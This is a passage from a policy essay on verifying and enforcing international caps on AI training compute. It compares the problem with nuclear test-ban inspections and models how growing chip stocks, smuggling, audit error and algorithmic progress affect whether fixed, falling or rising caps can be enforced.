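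Lying about a training run may be easier to punish than the run itself. The Commission can fine a developer up to the same maximum for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or for refusing access to a model. Inspectors who couldn't prove how much compute went into a model might still prove that the lab left a data centre out of its declaration.

### Confronting a state

Most of these methods depend on police and courts, which a cheating state would control. Rahman rates how well different measures would work against secret training at many small sites.

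| Measure | Against companies and other private groups | Against states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low |
| Registering clusters by memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low |

These ratings are based on judgement rather than measurement. The rating for whistleblowers is low because it is hard for one country to reach and protect people inside another country's secret project. Foreign intelligence services recruit such people, but they can't advertise for them or guarantee their safety.

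A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a site that another state finds suspicious. Rahman considers these visits especially useful against split runs, because the equipment at one site may contain evidence that leads to the others. Since a split run may be able to continue after losing one site, inspectors would have to visit all the suspected sites at about the same time.

As a precedent, Rahman cites 18 inspections a year that the United States and Russia conducted at each other's nuclear facilities from 2011 to 2022. The precedent is weaker than it looks, because 18 was the most that the New START treaty allowed each side per year, and the inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. They also took place at declared bases, where both sides already knew roughly what they would find. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections of undeclared sites, but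 no member appears to have requested one. Governments may be reluctant to make an accusation that could prove wrong or prompt a request in return.

The convention's limit of 4.5 days before inspectors must get access would work better for inspecting large data centres than small ones. A state couldn't remove 40,000 chips and their cooling and power equipment in that time, but it could easily remove 40 and give a plausible explanation for the empty room.

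A state can also refuse to cooperate. In 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency asked to visit two sites in North Korea where it suspected undeclared nuclear waste. North Korea said no and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. The inspectors had found the problem years earlier, but other governments couldn't agree on a response that worked. If a training run took only a few months, governments would have to agree far more quickly.

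A treaty could shorten disputes over a breach by settling some questions in advance. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines the US and China agreeing on what counts as a significant breach and what happens next. They could agree, for example, that refusing access for more than five days has the same consequences as a proven violation. The accuser would then not have to publish secret intelligence to make its case. But no agreement can force a government to carry out the consequences.

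Other states could retaliate most easily by resuming their own large training runs. This threat is credible because many of them would like to do so anyway. But carrying it out would end the cap, so it would hardly deter a state that wanted the cap to fail, and a state that had already finished its model would have a head start. Cutting off chip supplies would hurt a state that imports chips more than one that makes its own, and would do little about the chips either already has.

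Barnett says that in extreme cases states might have to use military force to disrupt a dangerous project, and accepts that leaders may be unwilling to commit to this. He also argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably be worried enough to enforce the rules on others. That is reasonable when enforcement means sanctions, which cost the enforcer money. It is much less convincing when enforcement means attacking a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons, because the enforcer has to weigh an uncertain danger from AI against an obvious danger of war.

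### Two disputes over nuclear tests

The United States and the Soviet Union faced similar problems when they tried to limit nuclear tests. In early 1963, Daley recounts, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. The inspections were meant to settle cases where seismologists couldn't tell an underground test from an earthquake, but they were also an opportunity for spying. Neither number came from a technical calculation, and Daley sees both as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. This gap, along with other disagreements, helped prevent a complete ban. The treaty they signed that year didn't cover underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

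Governments negotiating a compute cap might make the same compromise, limiting only the runs that need a large data centre and leaving out the smaller ones that would require intrusive searches. A fixed number of inspections would also be of little use without good leads. There are at least 10,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, so seven random visits a year would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of including a particular site.

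The second dispute was about measurement. To check the 150-kiloton limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, each side used seismic waves to estimate the size of the other's explosions. American officials considered these estimates accurate to within about a factor of two. A legal test of exactly 150 kilotons could be measured as anything from 75 to 300, and would appear to break the limit half the time. If errors of more than a factor of two happen one time in twenty, a test of 120 kilotons would appear to break it about a quarter of the time.

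In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations. Many seismologists disagreed. The hard rock at the main Soviet test site carries seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada, so a formula based on American tests made Soviet tests look larger than they were. In 1988 each country let the other measure a test at its site with instruments close to the explosion. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) credits this joint experiment with helping later arms-control agreements. The treaty came into force in 1990, with new rules for on-site measurement.

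Inspectors enforcing a compute cap would have to decide how far above the cap a lab's estimated compute must be before they accuse it. If they accuse every lab whose estimate is just above the cap, they will accuse some honest ones, but waiting for a wide margin effectively raises the cap. With the tenfold tolerance that Erben and colleagues suggest for the EU's rules, a lab under a cap of 10^24 FLOP could use nearly 10^25 FLOP to train a model before inspectors accused it.

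States could reduce this problem with an experiment like the one in 1988. Each side would train a model with a known amount of compute while the other side's inspectors tried to measure that amount. Both sides would then know how large the measurement errors were, and could agree on a margin of error before a dispute arose over a violation.

### Where the comparison with compute fails

Other countries can record the ground shaking from a nuclear explosion thousands of kilometres away, but a training run sends no comparable signal across a border. In the 1980s the two governments were arguing about the size of tests that both knew had happened, while a verifier of a compute cap may not know that a run took place.

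Inspecting a data centre may also reveal more than measuring an explosion does. Daley draws on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that proves compliance can also expose weaknesses. Better AI tools could help inspectors find violations, but would also let them learn more secrets from the same records. Daley therefore expects that better monitoring could make states less willing to accept it. Hashes and isolated re-runs would limit what inspectors learn, but they leave more doubt, which opponents at home can use to demand stricter checks.

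The incentives also differ. By the 1970s each superpower could destroy the other, whatever the size of its next nuclear test. Daley notes that some arms-control agreements depended on both sides accepting this balance, and that a race for advanced AI may have no such balance if the winner could gain a lasting monopoly. A state that expected to win would then have little reason to accept monitoring. Daley thinks an agreement to warn each other about large training runs is easier to reach than a cap, because it lets both sides keep developing AI.

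Above all, discovering a breach late could do more harm under a compute cap than it did under nuclear test limits. If the Soviet Union had tested a 200-kiloton bomb and the United States had needed a year to prove it, the military balance would have been almost the same. A forbidden training run could within a month produce the model that the cap was supposed to prevent.

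## How growing compute and better detection change the difficulty

A cap that inspectors can enforce this year may be unenforceable in three years, because evaders will have more chips to draw on. A simple model shows how fast monitoring has to improve to keep up:

largest hidden run = chip stock × share that escapes monitoring × speed per chip × time

Epoch AI's total for the end of 2025 is 20.2 million H100-equivalents. If the stock has grown about 2.5-fold since then, the world now has roughly 50 million. If 0.1% of them, or 50,000, escaped monitoring and one evader gathered them at one site, they could do about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in two years, at 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second each. That is slightly more than the highest proposed cap. It is also an upper limit, since hidden chips would probably have many owners and splitting a run across sites wastes compute.

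A fixed cap holds only while this product stays below it. If the chip stock doubles every year and nothing else changes, the escaping share has to halve every year. If better training methods also force governments to cut the cap to a third of its level each year, the share has to fall to a sixth of its level each year, reaching 1/216 of its starting value after three years.

Speed per chip and time matter less in the long run. Counting chips in H100-equivalents already accounts for faster chips, so the speed in the formula changes only if evaders use their chips better. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic could double the hidden run's compute, but only once. Epoch AI finds that the length of leading developers' training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, but that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. An evader under a treaty might accept two years,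 as Rahman assumes, but is unlikely to accept ten.

### Current growth rates

The computing power that chipmakers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, down from sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further more recently, but the apparent slowdown isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between generations of chips. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the total stock eventually grows at the same rate. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that total capacity grew 2.6-fold in the past year, and Epoch AI earlier put the average since 2022 at 3.3-fold a year.

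The table replaces the round numbers in the example with these rates.

| Growth in chip stock per year | Yearly fall in the cap | Required yearly fall in the escaping share | Share allowed after three years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2-fold | None | 2-fold | 1/8 of today's |
| 2-fold | 3-fold | 6-fold | 1/216 |
| 2.5-fold | None | 2.5-fold | 1/16 |
| 2.5-fold | 1.5-fold | 3.75-fold | 1/53 |
| 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 7.5-fold | 1/420 |
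| 2.5-fold | 60-fold | 150-fold | 1/3,400,000 |

The share of chips that a verifier can afford to lose track of is already tiny. In a two-year run, 40,000 H100s can reach 10^27 FLOP, and that is 0.08% of a stock of 50 million. Reaching 10^24 FLOP would take less than one chip in a million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says that most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Sales estimates therefore can't show whether 0.08% of the chips are missing, so a verifier would need records of individual chips.

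The best evidence on what share of chips escapes controls in practice comes from smuggling, and it is discouraging. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 was about 3% of the world's stock at the time and more than 16 times the number needed to perform 10^27 FLOP in two years. A treaty that included China should do better than export controls, but the share of chips that escapes would have to be about 40 times smaller to enforce even the highest proposed cap, given today's stock.

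### How fast the required compute is falling

Better training methods let a developer reach the same capability with less compute, which researchers call algorithmic progress. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Epoch AI's estimate is at the low end, with better techniques and data producing about a threefold fall each year. This range is too wide to give policymakers much guidance. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would in two years take about 10^25 at the lowest rate and 3 × 10^22 at the highest.

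Barnett doesn't explain the spread, but much of it could come from differences in what researchers measure. The first lab to reach some level of capability has to work out how to do it, while later labs can copy its methods and train on its model's outputs. Efficiency will therefore appear to improve much faster in a study of followers catching up than in a study of the leaders' own progress. The choice of metric also matters, because accuracy at predicting text mostly reflects pre-training, while test scores also include gains from reinforcement learning and sometimes from practising on material that resembles the test. If a study leaves out the compute that went into a teacher model, it will overstate how much better algorithms contributed to the student's performance. Some improvements also help large models more than small ones, so the measured rate can depend on the size of the models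 in the sample.

The higher estimates are probably the better guide for capabilities that already exist, because an evader can learn from existing models. The lower estimates seem more relevant to capabilities that nobody has reached, since a cap stops anyone from lawfully training a stronger model for the evader to learn from. A treaty could slow progress in both cases by restricting research, and Rahman assumes that efficiency would then improve by only 50% a year.

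Barnett expects compute-based governance to become infeasible if algorithmic progress continues unabated, for example once a single consumer graphics card can train a catastrophically dangerous model. The table shows how many years would pass before a single H100, which is more powerful than a consumer card, could do the training in two years.

| Compute the capability needs today | 1.5-fold progress a year | 3-fold | 60-fold |
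| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 FLOP | 9 years | 3.4 years | 11 months |
| 10^25 FLOP | 15 years | 5.5 years | 1.5 years |
| 10^26 FLOP | 20 years | 7.5 years | 2 years |
| 10^27 FLOP | 26 years | 9.6 years | 2.6 years |

These are extrapolations, and I don't expect the right-hand column to come true, because a model small enough to train on one chip may be unable to store as much knowledge as a much larger one. But comparing the columns shows that restricting research gains far more time than raising or lowering the starting point by a factor of ten.

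Inference also makes a cap on training compute harder to enforce. If heavier use of it can replace 99% of the training compute, as Ansari suggests, that is worth about four years of threefold annual progress. Epoch AI finds that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power in general. But Barnett notes that dangerous amounts of inference may need large clusters that inspectors already monitor.

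### What a constant audit error hides

Inside declared data centres, the share of computation that escapes monitoring is the share inspectors can't account for. Dean and Larsen hope to keep the error in their company audits to about 6%. If that percentage stays the same as companies add chips, the amount of computation they could hide will grow.

| Fleet (H100-equivalents) | 6% of the fleet | What that 6% could do in a month | In a year | Error that would rule out a year-long run of 10^26 FLOP |
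| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 6,000 | 6 × 10^24 FLOP | 7.5 × 10^25 | 8% |
| 1 million | 60,000 | 6 × 10^25 | 7.5 × 10^26 | 0.8% |
| 10 million | 600,000 | 6 × 10^26 | 7.5 × 10^27 | 0.08% |

For the smallest fleet, a 6% error is just small enough to rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP, provided the hidden work uses a 16-bit format. With the same error, seven runs at the highest proposed cap could go undetected every year in the largest fleet.

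The middle row is already out of date for the biggest sites. According to Epoch AI's data, the largest known AI data centre has 1.5 million H100-equivalents, so an auditor with a 6% error could overlook 90,000 of them. That is almost as much computing power as the world's largest data centre in September 2024, Colossus 1, which had 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Auditors can offset some of this growth by checking more. The number of random checks they need rises in proportion to the fleet, so an inspectorate can keep up if its budget grows with the industry. Errors of judgement are harder to reduce. If an auditor and a company disagree about whether 5% of the company's work counts as capabilities research, that 5% will still be in dispute after ten times as many checks.

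### Barnett's closing window

Barnett draws on these trends to argue that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide whether they want to. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments may conclude later that AI has become too dangerous to develop freely. The ability to restrain it is therefore worth keeping, even for a government that sees no reason to use it today.
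2. They would have to act before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, because nobody can prove that every copy is gone. Barnett includes models that could automate much of AI research, or that someone could modify into a dangerous one.
3. The practical way to act is to limit training compute. This works only while dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and models below the limit stay harmless.
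4. Current trends weaken both conditions. Chips are spreading to more owners and countries, distributed training and algorithms are improving, and companies are racing to automate AI research.
5. Governments could undo some of these changes only with difficulty, and others hardly at all.
6. Nobody can say in advance where the point of no return lies, so governments should act early instead of waiting for a clear warning.

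Barnett identifies fifteen ways of losing the ability and rates how reversible each one is.

| Barnett's rating | Losses |
| --- | --- |
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued algorithmic progress; new AI methods and inference scaling; the development of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; the release of models that can survive and spread by themselves |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chips; better distributed training; failed restrictions on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes |
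| Reversible | Evaders learning to defeat chip monitoring; the political influence of AI companies; states refusing verification; weak deterrence |

The losses also make each other worse. In Barnett's analysis, eight of the other fourteen losses can lead directly to a catastrophically dangerous model, and untracked chips make every advance in algorithms or distributed training more useful to anyone evading the cap.

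The ratings are judgements, but most are easy to defend. For example, nobody can unpublish a training method, but a government that has refused inspections can change its mind. Barnett is more careful about hardware than the table suggests. Chips that have spread widely might be impossible to gather up again, but a state could still declare chips it has put in hidden facilities. Three of the four reversible losses are political, and these are the main obstacles to governments agreeing on a cap now. A change of political mood could therefore reopen a good part of the window, though not the part closed by algorithms.

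The step from "nobody knows where the point of no return is" to "act early" is more debatable, because there could be plenty of time left, or none. Under the growth model, it is arguably already too late to police a 10^24 FLOP cap by finding hidden chips, since 40 old H100s are enough to break it. The case for acting early therefore depends on how burdensome the early steps would be. Barnett wants chipmakers to build always-on location checks into the next generation of chips, small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips, and governments to keep chipmaking equipment in countries likely to accept verification. Other steps include research on monitoring and talks with China. None of these steps would halt AI development, and most would be useful for export controls anyway. But they would be a real burden on small companies and universities that want their own hardware, and on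 countries that want their own chip industry.

### What gets easier

The growth model treats all chips alike, but new chips are easier to track than old ones, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that to stay true however few chips a violation needs. It is therefore better to split the hidden chips into two groups:

hidden chips = old chips × share hidden + new chips × share diverted

Suppose a treaty starts today with 50 million old chips, of which 0.1% are hidden, and diverters get only 0.01% of the new ones. If the stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it reaches about 780 million after three years. About 50,000 old chips and 73,000 new ones are then hidden, or 0.016% of the stock. The hidden share has fallen sixfold without any improvement in detection.

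This correction to the simple model is important, but it isn't enough to make a fixed cap work, because the number of hidden chips has still more than doubled. The verifier would have to keep diversion of new chips close to zero, or governments would have to slow production. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include caps on chip production, which are the most direct way to stop the stock from growing and probably the most expensive.

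Starting to track chips late makes verification harder for the same reason. Each year without tracking, the pool of old chips that a verifier will later have to search for grows by a factor of about 2.5.

Old chips wear out slowly. Epoch AI says that AI hardware generally lasts several years, though the figure is controversial, and that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service. If a tenth of the hidden chips failed each year, 50,000 would shrink to about 36,000 in three years. An evader can finish a two-year run well before wear becomes a serious problem, so wear helps enforcement mainly when a treaty lasts a decade or more.

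The biggest sites are becoming easier to see as they grow. The record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count, and Meta's Hyperion site may reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Ownership has also become more concentrated. Five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. But if total compute grew at its average rate since 2022, it rose about eightfold over that period, and the amount outside those five companies rose about sixfold. Barnett similarly points out that the number of chips in small countries is rising quickly, even though most chips are in the United States.

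The location of AI compute may help a treaty between the United States and China. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that, since 2022, about 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, so an agreement between the two governments would cover more than four-fifths of it.

Trade records can also expose diversion. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. But it published this in September 2026, by which time someone could have finished a training run using chips from the earliest shipments.

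Monitoring of declared sites has also improved, as the sensors and classifiers of 2026 show, but nobody has measured how fast. If a series of tests found that undetected cheating fell by 60% a year, that would show monitoring was keeping pace with the chips, but there are only a few experiments, mostly from one year and on different equipment.

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if monitoring at a declared site leaves too much doubt, the operator can, as a last resort, cut the power to every chip in the building from a single point. This does nothing about hidden sites, but it doesn't depend on sensors and works whether the cap is 10^24 or 10^27 FLOP. A lower cap still puts a violation within reach of more actors and makes enforcement more expensive.

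### A fixed cap

A fixed cap is the simplest to write and gives developers some certainty, but each year it restrains more of them and costs less to break. In mid-2025 Epoch AI counted 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP and could not rule out another 22. It estimated that only two of the 33 exceeded 10^26 FLOP, Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Claude Opus 4 at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. By July 2026 the largest known run was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI.

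Forecasts show a steep rise in the number of models above compute thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* predicts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives three scenarios for the higher threshold.

| Models above 10^26 FLOP | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By the start of 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
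| By the start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The conservative scenario assumes that investment levels off once developers have finished the clusters under construction, and the aggressive one assumes a trillion-dollar cluster by 2030. The counts include only notable, publicly known models and leave out new versions built on an old training run, so a rule that counted every version would catch more. Because the forecasts assume no cap, they indicate how many training runs developers would want to do but couldn't under a cap of 10^26 FLOP. Each of those runs would give someone a reason to cheat or to lobby for repeal.

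Cheaper hardware also makes cheating more affordable. The performance per dollar of AI chips has grown about 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the $31 million of hardware that Rahman estimates for a secret split run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $9 million in three years, even without a better way to split the run.

Ansari observes that the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP has not changed, while the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. The AI Act allows updates to the threshold but has no formula for them. A fixed reporting threshold mostly adds paperwork for models that are no longer near the frontier, but under a fixed cap, the gap between what the rule allows and what developers could build grows every year.

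### A falling cap

A cap meant to keep everyone below a certain level of capability has to fall as training becomes more efficient. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* warns that new techniques would soon make any fixed threshold outdated. Someone would have to decide how fast to lower the cap, and an expert panel could defend a wide range of rates because estimates of efficiency gains run from 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

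A falling cap also moves violations towards the sizes that are hardest to detect. A two-year training run needs 40,000 H100s to break a 10^27 cap, and satellites can probably find the building that houses them. If the cap fell threefold a year, 10,000 H100s would be enough after about 15 months, and satellite searches stop being reliable at roughly that size. If the cap fell 60-fold a year, it would take four months. The registration threshold would have to fall too, so inspectors would end up visiting universities and small companies.

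A cap that fell over time would make it hard for honest developers to plan. A lab that planned a lawful run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP might find it illegal by the time its chips arrived. Models trained under last year's cap would also remain in use, and they would be more powerful than any the new rule allowed.

### A rising cap

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP that would rise over time so that it affected only a few leading systems. Governments could likewise raise a cap on a schedule. In the table, each kind of cap starts at 10^26 FLOP in December 2026, with 50 million H100-equivalents in the world and 2.5-fold growth.

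| Type of cap | Level in December 2029 | H100s needed to break it in two years | Share of the world's chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falls 3-fold a year | 3.7 × 10^24 | 150 | 0.00002% |
| Fixed | 10^26 | 4,000 | 0.0005% |
| Rises 2.5-fold a year, like the chip stock | 1.6 × 10^27 | 62,500 | 0.008% |
| Rises 5-fold a year, like leading training runs since 2020 | 1.25 × 10^28 | 500,000 | 0.06% |

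If the cap rises as fast as the chip stock, the share a verifier can tolerate stays at today's 0.008%, and monitoring doesn't have to improve to stay as effective as it is now. If the cap rises fivefold a year, the verifier's job gets easier over time. That couldn't continue indefinitely, because leading runs can't keep growing twice as fast as the supply of chips.

Supporters of a rising cap can argue that it would stay far above anything an evader could hide, but that depends on the share of chips that are hidden. If 0.1% of today's chips are hidden, the largest declared site has 30 times that number. At 1.4%, the top of the AI Futures Project's range for a covert Chinese programme, 700,000 chips are hidden, nearly half as many as the largest site has. An evader that trained for two years could then use more compute than a declared project that trained for nine months.

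A rising cap also does not hold AI at any particular level. It slows the leading developers and keeps hidden projects behind them, which matters a lot to a government that mainly fears a rival will secretly pull ahead. But the cap only postpones the danger for a government that fears what a model trained with 10^27 FLOP could do, whoever trains it. In Barnett's view, a regime that permits any catastrophically dangerous system may fail to preserve the option of restraint, and a cap that keeps rising will eventually permit one if more compute keeps producing more capable models.
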